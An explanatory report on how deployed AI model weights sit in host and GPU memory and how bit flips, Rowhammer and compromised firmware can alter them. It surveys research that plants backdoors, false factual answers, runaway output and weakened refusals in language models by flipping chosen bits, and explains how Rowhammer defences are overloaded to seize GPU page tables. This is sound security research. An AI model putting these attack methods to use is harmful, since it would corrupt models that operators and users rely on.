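# Memory-integrity failures and the security of deployed AI models

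## Where a running model's weights are kept, and what can alter them

The AI model behind a chatbot consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training produces the weights, and a comparatively short program uses them to turn a user's text into a reply. RAND, an American research institute, describes weights as "the learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities of an AI model". If the weights change, the model's behaviour can change even when the program and the user's text stay the same.

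While a model serves users, its weights are stored as bits in computer memory. A memory cell that held a 0 may later read as a 1 without anyone intending to change it, which engineers call a bit flip. Someone with enough control over the machine can also overwrite the weights directly. Both are failures of memory integrity. Chip makers have dealt with accidental failures since the early 1970s, but the concern that someone might alter an AI model this way after its developer has tested and released it is much more recent.

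### From the file to the arithmetic units

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights that anyone may download, is a useful example because *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how it is loaded into a machine. Before loading, the model is an 805 GB file, or roughly four bits per weight, on a solid-state drive or network storage. The operator's storage administrators can write to this file, as can any program or account with write permission.

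When the service starts, the operating system reads the weights file into host memory, the main memory attached to the machine's ordinary processor. *UMLoad* (Wang, Yang and Chen, 2026) describes the loading sequence used by four common serving programs. The file first goes into the page cache, a part of host memory where the operating system keeps recently read files. The program then copies the weights to the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). Finally, it reserves more memory for working data, mainly the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that a language model doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that on a training cluster of 504 GPUs, the data also passed through a buffer belonging to the training software, between the page cache and the GPU.

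The copy in the page cache can outlast the service that loaded it. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of start-up times in the serving program vLLM, had to flush this cache between runs to force a fresh read from the drive. A restarted service may therefore load its weights from host memory without reading the file on the drive. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can write anywhere in host memory, while an ordinary program can write only to its own part. Devices such as graphics and network cards can also write directly to host memory. Hardware called the IOMMU limits where they can write, if the operator has enabled and configured it properly.

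Weights are stored differently in GPU memory than in the file. Zhu and colleagues spread DeepSeek-V4-Pro over four GPUs and found 217 GB on each, or 868 GB in all, which is 63 GB more than the file. A little over half of the excess is duplication, because each GPU holds its own copy of about 11 GB of weights that all four need. The rest comes from rearranging the numbers into the layout that the GPU's programs use. Other software also converts the numbers. *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) describes a program that widens 8-bit weights to 32 bits as it copies them. A byte-by-byte comparison of GPU memory with the file would therefore show differences everywhere, even if every weight were correct.

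The serving program can write to this memory. So can the GPU's driver (the software through which the operating system controls the card) and the card's firmware (low-level software built into the device that runs beneath the operating system). The design is meant to prevent other customers' programs on the same card from writing to it.

The weights travel in pieces from GPU memory through small, fast caches on the chip to the circuits that multiply them. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites timings for one consumer card of about 300 nanoseconds for a fetch from memory and 20 from the nearest cache. Other pieces soon replace those in the caches, so an error there usually affects only the current computation, as does an error in a multiplier. An error in GPU memory recurs every time the model reads the affected weight, until someone reloads it.

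Some machines can send weights from the drive straight to the GPU, bypassing host memory. In many laptops and small devices the two processors share one pool of memory, but copying the weights within it is still useful. Wang and colleagues point out that if the GPU used the page-cache copy directly, anything the ordinary processor later wrote there would change what the GPU reads. Their system avoids the copying by giving the GPU sole ownership of those parts of memory, and rebuilds the page-cache copy from the file if a program asks for it.

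When a model is too large for a machine's memory, the machine can keep loading weights while the model runs. *The Ingestion Tax* reports a run of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on a single Apple computer with 128 GB of memory. For each token (a word or part of a word), the machine fetches 24 GiB of weights from a 1.4 TB pool stored partly on its drive. A change to the stored weights would take effect in the middle of a conversation.

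### How DRAM stores a bit

Host memory and most GPU memory are DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. Each memory cell has a capacitor that holds the charge and a transistor that connects the capacitor to the wiring. The charge leaks away, so a circuit called the memory controller has to refresh it before a 1 turns into a 0. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) gives the usual interval between refreshes of the same cells as 64 milliseconds in DDR4, the older standard for host memory, and 32 milliseconds in DDR5.

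Cells form a grid of rows and columns, and a set of these grids makes up a bank. To read data, the controller activates a whole row, which connects every cell in it to sensing circuits. These amplify the faint charges and hold the row's contents in a row buffer. The controller then selects the requested data and closes the row before opening another in the same bank. Reading partly drains the cells, as *Autoformalizing Memory Specifications with Agents* (2026) notes, so the sensing circuits must restore each value immediately.

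On the NVIDIA A6000, the workstation card that Lin and colleagues studied, each memory bank has 16,000 to 32,000 rows of one or two kilobytes. A two-kilobyte row can hold 1,024 16-bit weights. The physically adjacent row may hold more of the same model or another program's data. The operating system and the driver keep programs apart by controlling which addresses each may use, but the charges in neighbouring rows still affect one another electrically. Rowhammer exploits this interaction by activating one row rapidly and repeatedly to flip bits in the rows beside it.

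Graphics processors use two kinds of DRAM. GDDR consists of flat chips arranged around the processor, and it appears in consumer and workstation cards and in some servers. HBM goes into data-centre accelerators. Its makers stack several layers of DRAM, run vertical wires through them, and mount the stack beside the processor on a shared slab of silicon, an arrangement that *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) describes. The gain is in the number of connections. A flat DRAM chip typically has 4 to 16 data pins, according to Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, where an HBM chip has thousands. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemExplorer*, list the resulting capacities and speeds:

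| Memory | Unit | Capacity | Peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | one chip | 2 GB | 64 GB/s |
| GDDR7 | one chip | 3 GB | 128 GB/s |
| HBM3E | stack of 8 layers | 24 GB | 1 TB/s |
| HBM4 | stack of 12 layers | 36 GB | 2 TB/s |

NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a current graphics card, carries 96 GB of GDDR7, and the company's Rubin data-centre processors use HBM4. HBM stacks memory chips to provide more bandwidth, but like GDDR it stores data in leaking cells arranged in rows and banks. In the HBM2 chips that Olgun and colleagues tested, the controller should send a refresh command every 3.9 microseconds on average, so that every cell is refreshed within about 32 milliseconds.

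A few accelerators avoid DRAM. Wu and colleagues mention NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX processors, which together hold 128 GB in SRAM, a faster and bulkier memory on the processor chip. SRAM stores a bit in the state of a small circuit and needs no refreshing. It can still suffer faults, but not the draining of charge from neighbouring rows that affects DRAM.

### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

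Security engineers distinguish three properties that an owner may want data to have. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the data, availability means that the data are there when someone needs them, and integrity means that the data are exactly what they are supposed to be.

If a bank runs a chatbot for its customers and an outsider reads their conversations, the bank has lost confidentiality. Hardware can also cause this kind of failure. NC State's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* (2025) announced a flaw in the hardware beneath AI systems that exposes users' private data. If the chatbot goes down, the bank has lost availability. If a few weights change in memory and the chatbot starts fluently quoting the wrong overdraft fee to everyone who asks, the bank has an integrity failure.

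One event can belong under two headings, since a changed weight may also crash the service. But one kind of protection does not provide the others. For instance, operating systems fill memory with zeros before giving it to a new program, so that the last program's data cannot leak. On the laptop-class chip that Wang and colleagues tested, zeroing a 6 GB KV cache took 0.63 seconds. This protects secrets but does not keep the new contents correct afterwards. Wrong weights can also be harder to notice than an outage, because a chatbot with a few of them may keep answering in the same confident tone.

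### Four sources of alteration

Weights can change without an attacker, because cosmic rays disturb memory cells, and cells wear out or leave the factory weak. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites a two-year Huawei study of 15,000 AI accelerators, which recorded an average of 35 errors per device per month in HBM2, an older generation of memory. That is around 500 times the figure *RangeGuard* gives for DDR4, though the machines and workloads differed too much for a clean comparison. Newer generations correct many errors inside the chip, but in one GPU cluster that *RangeGuard* cites, errors affecting several bits at once still got out of the memory about every 18 hours. Accidental errors occur regardless of what the bits represent, and most will not hit the weight that would do the most harm if changed.

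A co-tenant, meaning another customer or program on the same machine or accelerator, can choose what to disturb, within limits. This attacker doesn't need administrator rights but must be able to run programs directly on the GPU, which someone who can only send messages to a chatbot cannot do. The attacker's data must also share physical memory with the victim's. Lin and colleagues assume all of these conditions in their work on Rowhammer, and specifically that both sets of data are in the same memory bank. They also assume that the operator has switched off error-correcting code (ECC), the extra stored bits that let memory detect and repair some errors.

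Some cloud services let customers take turns on one GPU, and NVIDIA sells cards that can be divided among users. NVIDIA's *Where AI and Graphics Converge* advertises up to four "fully isolated instances" of 24 GB on the RTX PRO 6000 server card. If an operator gives each customer whole GPUs, customers don't share GPU memory. A model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which takes up 217 GB on each of four GPUs, leaves little memory to share, so the risk from other customers is mainly to smaller models on rented or divided hardware.

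A compromised privileged component can alter a model's weights without exploiting electrical effects, because it already has the ability to write to memory. These components include the kernel, the GPU driver, the firmware of various devices, and the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to manage a server remotely. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes the security firm Eclypsium as saying that a running model involves "a hierarchy of software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors, and I/O devices". Eclypsium worked with NVIDIA to demonstrate such tampering, which Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, describes as invisible to traditional security controls.

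To use this route, an attacker must first gain control of one of those parts through a software flaw, a stolen administrator's password or a corrupted update. This is much harder than renting time on a GPU, but still feasible. NVIDIA's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in a firmware package that many servers use for their management controllers.

Physically tampering with a machine requires access to it, time and usually some equipment. Data-centre staff, repair contractors and anyone who handles the hardware on its way to the customer have the access and the time. They can swap a drive or attach a device. Host memory often comes in plug-in modules, and someone can remove a module or insert a device between it and its socket. HBM is harder to reach because it sits in the same package as the processor. When a model runs on a phone or laptop, whoever holds the device has physical access.

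### The tested file and the copy that answers

A developer tests a model, decides that it is fit for release and publishes it as a file. An operator can use a digital signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published. However, users get their answers from a copy in memory, which has a different layout and is on a machine the developer may never have seen. The developer's tests also ran on a copy in memory. Their results apply to the user's copy only if both copies still match the file, and the signature cannot show that they do.

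According to Zhu and colleagues, a service loads its weights when it first starts, returns from idleness, adds capacity to meet rising demand, or recovers from a fault. Between loads, it keeps using the same copy. Hardware checks also tend to happen at startup. NVIDIA describes attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of the software and settings it started with, as "typically a one-time startup event". Attestation can establish that the machine started in a known state, but it does not detect a bit that flips a week later.

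Links between GPUs are so fast that operators can load a new machine's weights from one that is already running instead of from the file. Zhu and colleagues did this in a chain of up to eight machines, each reading from the one before it, and loaded them all in about a third of a second. Unless somebody checked the weights between machines, a wrong value in the first would reach every other machine in the chain.

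## What a single changed bit does to a model

A flipped bit can change a weight by a thousandth of its value or multiply it by 65,536, depending on the bit's position. Even a large change may have no effect that a user would notice, because the weight is one of billions. But researchers have found individual bits in language models that, when flipped, leave a model that could pass an exam unable to produce anything usable.

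### How bits represent a weight

Developers usually train models with floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation but use powers of two instead of ten. In scientific notation, −0.052 is written as −5.2 × 10⁻². The minus sign, the digits 5.2 and the power −2 correspond to a floating-point number's sign, mantissa and exponent.

The FP16 format has 16 bits, with one for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the mantissa. If the exponent bits spell the whole number e and the mantissa bits spell m, the size of an ordinary FP16 number is

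2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1,024).

A weight of 0.5 has exponent bits 01110, which is binary for 14, and mantissa bits that are all zero, so its value is 2⁻¹ × 1. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 01110 into 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, which is 32,768. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit instead gives 0.500488, a change of about a tenth of a percent. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) use the same number in *SBFA* to show how much the effect of a flip depends on the bit's position.

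BF16, another 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits and only seven for the mantissa. It is less precise but covers a much wider range, which makes training more stable. The formula subtracts 127 from the stored exponent instead of 15, so 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126. Flipping the exponent's top bit changes it to 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If the weight is between 1 and 2, the same flip sets every exponent bit to 1. The format reserves that pattern for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined calculation.

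Operators often save memory by converting a trained model to a smaller format such as INT8, which stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127. The program multiplies that number by a scale that many weights share. The top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1. With a scale of 0.01, the weight 0.03 is stored as the whole number 3, or 00000011. Flipping the top bit gives −128 + 3 = −125, so the weight becomes −1.25. That is a serious error, but with this scale no flip in a weight can take it outside −1.28 to 1.27.

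| Format | Original weight | Top exponent bit flipped (top bit in INT8) | Lowest bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.5 | 32,768 | 0.500488 |
| BF16 | 0.5 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.503906 |
| INT8, scale 0.01 | 0.03 | −1.25 | 0.02 |

Most of the research below concerns these formats, but operators have been moving to smaller ones. According to *Diagnosing FP4 inference* (2026), 8-bit floating point is already widely supported, and 4-bit floating point (FP4) is now practical for large language models. An FP4 weight has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit (*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, 2025). Its value lies between −6 and 6. Each group of 16 or 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale (*TetraJet-v2*, 2025). Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 3, so a single weight can't become enormous as it can in BF16. However, an error in the shared scale changes the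 whole group.

### How an error spreads through the layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. To calculate one output, a typical layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If one of those weights is 32,768 instead of 0.5, that output is badly wrong. The next layer uses it in all of its sums, so every later number is wrong to some degree.

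Models also rescale their numbers between layers to keep them at a manageable size, and one huge value disrupts this step. Suppose a layer receives 3,072 numbers, as in Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5-mini, all about 1 in size except one that has jumped to 32,768. A common method divides every number by the root mean square of the list, which is now about 591. The wrong number becomes about 55, while the others, which carried nearly everything that distinguished one user's text from another's, shrink to less than 0.002.

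This may help explain a result from Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*. They found that a single bit flip can make a model tend to produce the same repeated string for different inputs.

The arithmetic fails at still larger values. FP16 cannot hold a finite number above 65,504, so doubling 32,768 gives infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. The program may then stop with an error, which interrupts the service but alerts the operator.

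Most errors shrink as they pass through later layers. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) simulated single bit flips in three language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights. Accuracy hardly changed when they disturbed a calculation in the early or middle layers, but it fell when they disturbed one in the last three or four, where few layers remain to dilute the error. Steps that lengthen a list of numbers reduced the damage, while steps that shorten it concentrated the damage.

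A wrong weight can do more harm than one wrong calculation because it stays in memory. On a test of writing short programs, the three models' average score was 42.4% when no errors were introduced. A single miscalculation while the models processed the prompt lowered the average to 40.2%, and a flipped bit in a weight lowered it to 38.2%. Flips in the KV cache generally did less harm than flips in the weights.

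### What random flips do

Huang and colleagues flipped bits at random locations, repeated the experiment ten times for each question, and used 13 tests of reasoning, languages, mathematics and programming. Average accuracy across the three models never fell by more than about five percentage points.

The loss of accuracy varies widely with the position of the flipped bit. On a yes-or-no reading test, flipping the top exponent bit of an intermediate result cut Phi's accuracy from 84% to 63%, while flips in the other 15 positions left it above 80%. If errors fall equally often on all 16 positions, the top exponent bit alone would lower average accuracy by 1.3 points. Huang and colleagues measured the same average loss for random errors of this kind, so that one position could account for practically all of the damage.

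The number format matters for the same reason. Models recovered best from errors in integers, followed by FP16, 32-bit floating point and BF16. BF16 and 32-bit floating point both have eight exponent bits, but these make up half of a BF16 number and only a quarter of a 32-bit one, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit the exponent in BF16.

Some flips have no effect because the model never uses the affected weight. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains separate blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Huang and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts version of Phi that used only 20–30% of its experts on their questions. A flipped weight bit lowered its score on a science test by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for the ordinary version. The router was much more sensitive to flips, but it holds less than 0.1% of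 the weights, so a random flip seldom hits it.

*Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials of random bit flips in OPT-125M, a small and old language model, with weights in INT8. Each trial flipped about three in every 10,000 bits, or some 200,000 flips for a model of this size. In most trials the model's ability to predict text stayed close to normal, but in 26 trials (5.2%) it collapsed. The researchers then replayed flips from some of the failed trials one at a time and found single bits that could cause the collapse.

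The kind of wrong answer a model gives also depends on the rate of random errors. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated rising error rates in models with 1 to 8 billion weights and sorted the corrupted answers into four kinds. At the lowest rates, most read fluently but contained faulty reasoning. As the rate rose on mathematics problems, some answers drifted between languages or stopped early, and at high rates the models produced strings of nonsense. Huang and colleagues also saw DeepSeek's model sometimes switch from English to Chinese.

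On programming tasks the change was abrupt, and all of the spoiled answers were nonsense above one flipped bit per billion. That rate is 128 flips in a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights. Wen and colleagues put the typical error rate of data-centre DRAM with error correction about a hundred to a thousand times lower, which is roughly one flipped bit in such a model, or none. At that level, a spoiled answer is most likely to be fluent, and a user could mistake it for an ordinary error of reasoning.

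### The 2019 attack

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) showed that flipping a few chosen bits can do far more damage than flipping many at random. In INT8, the weights of ResNet-18, a model that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, took up 93 million bits. Flipping 100 of these at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but flipping 13 chosen bits lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing. ResNet-50 has more than twice as many bits, but 11 chosen flips were enough to break it.

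Flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to make the floating-point version of ResNet-18 malfunction. Rakin and colleagues therefore concentrated on INT8, where no single weight can become enormous. They simulated all of these changes, assuming that an attacker could produce the same ones in DRAM.

One of Rakin and colleagues' findings seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' later work on language models. In VGG-16, an older image model, 20 chosen flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing among ten categories, while 20 in the last layer left it at 85%. Early errors grew in VGG-16, but Huang and colleagues found that language models absorbed them. It probably matters that language models add each layer's result to a running total, so that earlier values also reach later layers directly, and that VGG-16 has no such bypass. The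 errors also differed, since Huang and colleagues disturbed one random calculation at a time, while Rakin and colleagues changed weights they knew to be important.

### What chosen flips do to language models

In *SBFA*, Guo and colleagues reduced the number of bit flips needed to collapse a model's accuracy to one. They tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In BF16, flipping one chosen bit reduced every model's score to 0%, including that of Qwen3-14B, which had scored 77%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the models had stopped giving answers in a usable form. A flip found with MMLU also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score to 0% on school mathematics and from 79% to 32% on elementary science questions.

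Guo and colleagues considered only bit flips that left a weight within the normal range of its layer, so the new value would have been ordinary for another weight in that layer. They excluded extreme values partly because these tend to crash the program.

In BF16, the researchers found between 8 and 53 bits per model that could each push the MMLU score below the level of random guessing. Qwen3-14B had 40 such bits out of about 237 billion. The true number may be higher because they tested only a small selection, but a random flip would hit one of those 40 about once in six billion tries. When they limited the flips to INT8 weights, they found two such bits in each of six models and none in Gemma 3 12B, which took five flips to fall below that level. All the flips were simulated. The scores came from 100 questions per test, and the paper reports whichever of three runs was best for the attacker.

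*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) also reports that flipping a single critical bit could lead to flawed, false or harmful output. It covers Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models in .gguf, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, and describes triggering the flip remotely.

**Endless output.** In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models keep generating text. A model ends its reply by producing a special stop token, and they found that in mixture-of-experts models a small set of experts strongly influences when this happens. They simulated bit flips in the routers of four models, using three flips for each expert they wanted to keep the router from selecting.

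The attack flipped 111 bits across 37 experts in Mixtral, a model with 47 billion weights. Replies on a news-sorting task became about 26 times as long, while accuracy fell only from 84% to 80%. A customer who pays by the token would face a much larger bill for similar answers. The experiment stopped every reply at 1,024 tokens, so it could not show that replies would be endless. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the broader of two versions of the attack destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text, which an operator would notice quickly.

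**Wrong answers on chosen inputs.** In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) changed a model's answers to two questions and tried to leave the rest alone, which would attract less attention than making the model fail everywhere. After three bit flips in BF16, or four in INT8, Qwen3-8B named William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States and Chimborazo as the world's highest mountain. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights needed seven flips to give similar false answers, and Llama 3.1 8B needed 13 or 14.

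Plausible falsehoods, such as answers naming a real president (Harrison) and a real mountain (Chimborazo), were easier to plant. The researchers needed 4 flips to make Qwen3-8B give those answers, but 32 to make it answer with "Sakiko" and the invented "Mount Anon". The model's score on school mathematics was 81% after the plausible version and dropped to 60% after the implausible one.

Even the successful attacks had side effects. Llama 3.1 8B scored 36% on a general trivia test afterwards. An earlier attack in the same comparison, which had a different aim, used 50 flips, yet the model still scored 61%. Someone who regularly tested the model on factual questions might notice a change, but a customer asking about other things might not. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends this kind of attack to agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps.

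Guo and colleagues went beyond simulation and used Rowhammer to flip bits on a desktop computer with two 4 GB modules of DDR3, an older generation of host memory than DDR4. They also tested a DDR4 module. An 8-billion-weight model needs 16 GB in BF16, twice what the desktop had, so the test scores probably came from the GPU server on which they had worked out which bits to flip.

A model with a hidden trigger, or backdoor, behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) created backdoors in image models by flipping bits in real memory. They used three DDR4 modules from different makers and two small models that sort pictures into ten categories. When a picture had a small patch in its corner, the altered models put it in the attackers' chosen category about 90% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from between 90% and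 94% but stayed above 83%.

The flips account for only part of the 90%, because the researchers designed the patch itself to mislead the model. On one of the modules, the patch alone fooled an unaltered model 62% of the time in INT8 and 49% in 32-bit floating point. With the flips, the rates were 95% and 90%. The attack also took 70 to 434 flips in the INT8 versions, rather than one. Roy and colleagues left language models to future work.

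Chosen flips can also weaken a language model's refusals of harmful requests, as *PrisonBreak* (2024) reported.

### How far the one-bit claim holds

Simulations show that one changed bit can break a model, but only under several conditions. *SBFA*, *TFL* and *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* all assume that the attacker has a complete copy of the weights. That is realistic for a model that anyone can download, but not for one whose developer keeps the weights secret, unless someone steals them. Without the weights, an attacker is limited to flipping bits more or less at random.

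Developers often build new models on top of public ones, so an attacker who downloads a public model may also learn about the models built on it. Wang and colleagues tested this by taking bit flips identified in a public language model and applying them, without a new search, at the same positions in models built on it that handle both images and text. The effect varied with the method used to pick the bit, both in the original models and in the ones built on them.

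The number of flips needed also depends on the model and the test. In *TFL*'s comparison, the one-bit attack needed two flips for the 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model. After a single flip, the INT8 version of Qwen3-8B got almost nothing right in reading and mathematics but still answered 29% of trivia questions correctly. Some kinds of flip do very little even in large numbers. *SBFA* cites an earlier experiment in which 500 flipped sign bits left a small Qwen model at 94% on a test of telling positive reviews from negative ones.

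Physical attacks are more constrained than simulated ones because most bits in a DRAM chip cannot be flipped. Roy and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.05% of cells are vulnerable to Rowhammer. If the 40 critical bits of Qwen3-14B were placed in such memory at random, the chance that at least one occupied a vulnerable cell would be about one in 50. That cell would also have to flip in the right direction, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Physical attacks therefore depend on the attacker being able to influence where the model's data is stored in memory.

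The locations of weak cells vary from chip to chip, even among chips of the same design. Host memory is divided into 4-kilobyte pages, and 7% of the pages in Roy and colleagues' first module had at least one vulnerable cell, compared with 37% in the second and 61% in the third. An attacker who has studied one module therefore knows little about where the weak cells are in another.

Rowhammer also tends to flip more than the intended bit. Roy and colleagues showed the consequences with OneFlip, an earlier backdoor attack that needs only one changed bit in the whole model. When they carried it out in real memory, other weak cells nearby flipped as well. Some of these held sign or exponent bits, and the model became less accurate on ordinary pictures. OneFlip worked well in one of six combinations of model and memory module. In the other five, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from more than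 90% to between 52.5% and 77.7%, a drop large enough that the attack would be hard to hide.

ROBBIN did better because its designers accounted for the unintended flips, which required a map of the weak cells in each module. A defender can use the same map to keep a model's weights off vulnerable pages. When Roy and colleagues did this on one module, accuracy on ordinary pictures returned to 91%, and the patch worked no better than on an unaltered model. Avoiding those pages would leave a modest share of the first module's memory unused, and more than half of the third's.

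There is less physical evidence for graphics memory. GPUHammer lowered the accuracy of AI models by flipping bits in the GDDR6 memory of an NVIDIA A6000, and *PrisonBreak* describes the first flips of chosen bits on a graphics card, also an A6000. None of the physical experiments described here used the HBM of data-centre accelerators.

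## How Rowhammer flips bits in graphics memory

Rowhammer lets a program change data it has no permission to write, by disturbing the rows of memory next to its own. Researchers described the effect in host memory in 2014, and a year later Google's Project Zero used it to gain control of a computer's kernel. The first bit flips on a graphics card with its own memory appeared in 2025, and by April 2026 three groups had used flips on the card to take over the whole computer.

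### A race against refresh

Activating a row of DRAM cells switches its control wire on and off, which slightly speeds up the loss of charge from cells in neighbouring rows. One activation makes no practical difference, but after many thousands, a nearby cell may have lost so much charge that the sensing circuits misread it. The next refresh makes the mistake permanent by writing the wrong value back at full strength.

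A refresh that comes before a bit flips restores the correct charge, and the attacker has to start again. Success therefore depends on how many activations fit between two refreshes of the same row. On the A6000, the card that Lin and colleagues attacked in GPUHammer, the limit is about 500,000 activations per memory bank.

The direction of a flip depends on the cell's wiring. Losing charge turns a 1 into a 0 in cells where a full charge stands for 1, and a 0 into a 1 in cells where it stands for 0. A weak cell may flip readily or rarely, depending on the data in the surrounding cells.

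The Rowhammer threshold is the smallest number of activations that flips a nearby bit. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests that measured it at 139,000 for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, the low-power memory used in phones and thin laptops. Those figures are for the weakest cells, and most cells withstand more. The threshold has fallen because manufacturers keep shrinking the cells, which leaves them holding less charge and sitting closer together.

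More frequent refreshing was once a plausible remedy. If an attacker can make 500,000 activations between refreshes, refreshing four times as often cuts this to 125,000, which is below the DDR3 threshold. Staying below a threshold of 4,800 would require refreshing more than a hundred times as often. A bank can't serve data while it is refreshing, so this would leave little or no time for reads and writes.

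### Target row refresh

Since DDR4, memory makers have built a more selective defence, called target row refresh, into their chips. A circuit in the chip tracks which rows the controller activates unusually often, and the chip gives their neighbours an extra refresh during the ordinary refresh cycle. The neighbours keep their data if this extra refresh comes before the number of activations reaches the threshold for flipping bits.

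A bank has tens of thousands of rows, but the circuit can track only a few of them. Attackers can overload it with activity elsewhere in the bank, so that it misses some of the rows they are hammering. Researchers first did this to DDR4 in 2020. An attack called Blacksmith later produced up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte in DDR4, and other attacks have since flipped bits in DDR5.

Manufacturers don't publish how their versions of target row refresh work, so a buyer can't tell from a data sheet how well a chip resists Rowhammer. Independent researchers can find out only by attacking the chip.

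Newer standards include stronger defences. With refresh management, the memory controller gives a busy bank extra time for protective refreshes. Per-row activation counting keeps a separate count for every row, so limited room is no longer a problem. When Lin and colleagues published *GPUHammer* in 2025, they knew of no commercial system that used either defence. In *GPUThor*, a 2026 follow-up from the same University of Toronto group, Lin, Qu and colleagues noted that some GDDR6X graphics memory uses refresh management.

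### Why graphics memory seemed harder to disturb

For most of Rowhammer's history, researchers worked on host memory, and they had reasons to expect less success with graphics cards. A GPU's memory has about four times the latency of a CPU's, which limits how fast a simple program can activate rows. Graphics memory also refreshes its rows at least as often as host memory, and in some comparisons twice as often, so an attacker has less time to flip bits between refreshes.

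The memory's layout was another obstacle, because a Rowhammer attacker needs to know which data sit in physically neighbouring rows. On an ordinary computer, privileged software can see physical addresses, and researchers had already worked out how those addresses map to rows. On its GPUs, NVIDIA hides both the addresses and the mapping, even from the machine's administrator.

Researchers study host memory on test boards that send commands straight to the chips, but no openly available board did this for GDDR6. They could therefore study the graphics card's built-in defences only by running programs on the card.

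A CPU attack adapted directly to the GPU activated rows at about a fifth of the rate the memory allowed. Lin and colleagues came close to the maximum by spreading the work across many parallel threads, which GPUs are designed to run.

### Eight flips on an RTX A6000

GPUHammer used an A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 and ECC switched off. Lin and colleagues tested four of its memory banks for about 30 hours each and found eight bit flips, with at least one in every bank. Six of the eight went from 0 to 1. The weakest cell flipped after about 12,300 activations, close to the figure for DDR4, so the cells in graphics memory were about as fragile as those in ordinary memory, even though they had been hard to attack.

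The researchers then used four of the flips, one at a time, against five image-recognition models with FP16 weights. Two of the flips hit a weight's top exponent bit, and either one could ruin any of the five models, lowering accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.7% to 0.1%, and ResNet50's from 80.3% to less than 0.1%.

The other two flips hit mantissa bits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. None of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the researchers could not do the same damage to models with 32-bit weights.

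These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model. In each attempt, the researchers moved the model to a different memory location so that the flip hit a different weight. They didn't need to know which weights were important. On average, it took eight attempts to reduce a model's accuracy by more than 99%. This is consistent with the earlier simulations, in which a single exponent flip in a randomly chosen weight broke ResNet-18.

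The result may not apply to large language models. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, random flips lowered such models' scores by only a few points on average. The operator of an image model that drops to 0.1% accuracy would also probably notice soon.

Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about the flaw in January 2025, and NVIDIA confirmed it. In July the company published a security notice recommending that customers switch on ECC.

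### From damaging a model to controlling the machine

In early April 2026, three studies used bit flips to attack graphics cards' page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. This is a more ambitious attack than corrupting model weights.

Each program on a GPU uses its own set of addresses. Page tables translate these into physical locations, and the driver sets the tables up so that one program's addresses never lead to another program's data. NVIDIA cards store the tables in the same GPU memory as other data, so Rowhammer can flip bits in them too. A flip can make one of the attacker's addresses lead to the wrong physical location. If that location holds another page table, the attacker can edit the translations directly and then read and write all of the card's memory.

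An attacker who controls the page tables avoids most of the physical limits on bit-flip attacks against AI models. Flipping weights directly requires weak cells that are in the right places and flip in the right direction. With page-table control, the attacker needs a suitable flip only once and can then write any value to any weight with ordinary instructions.

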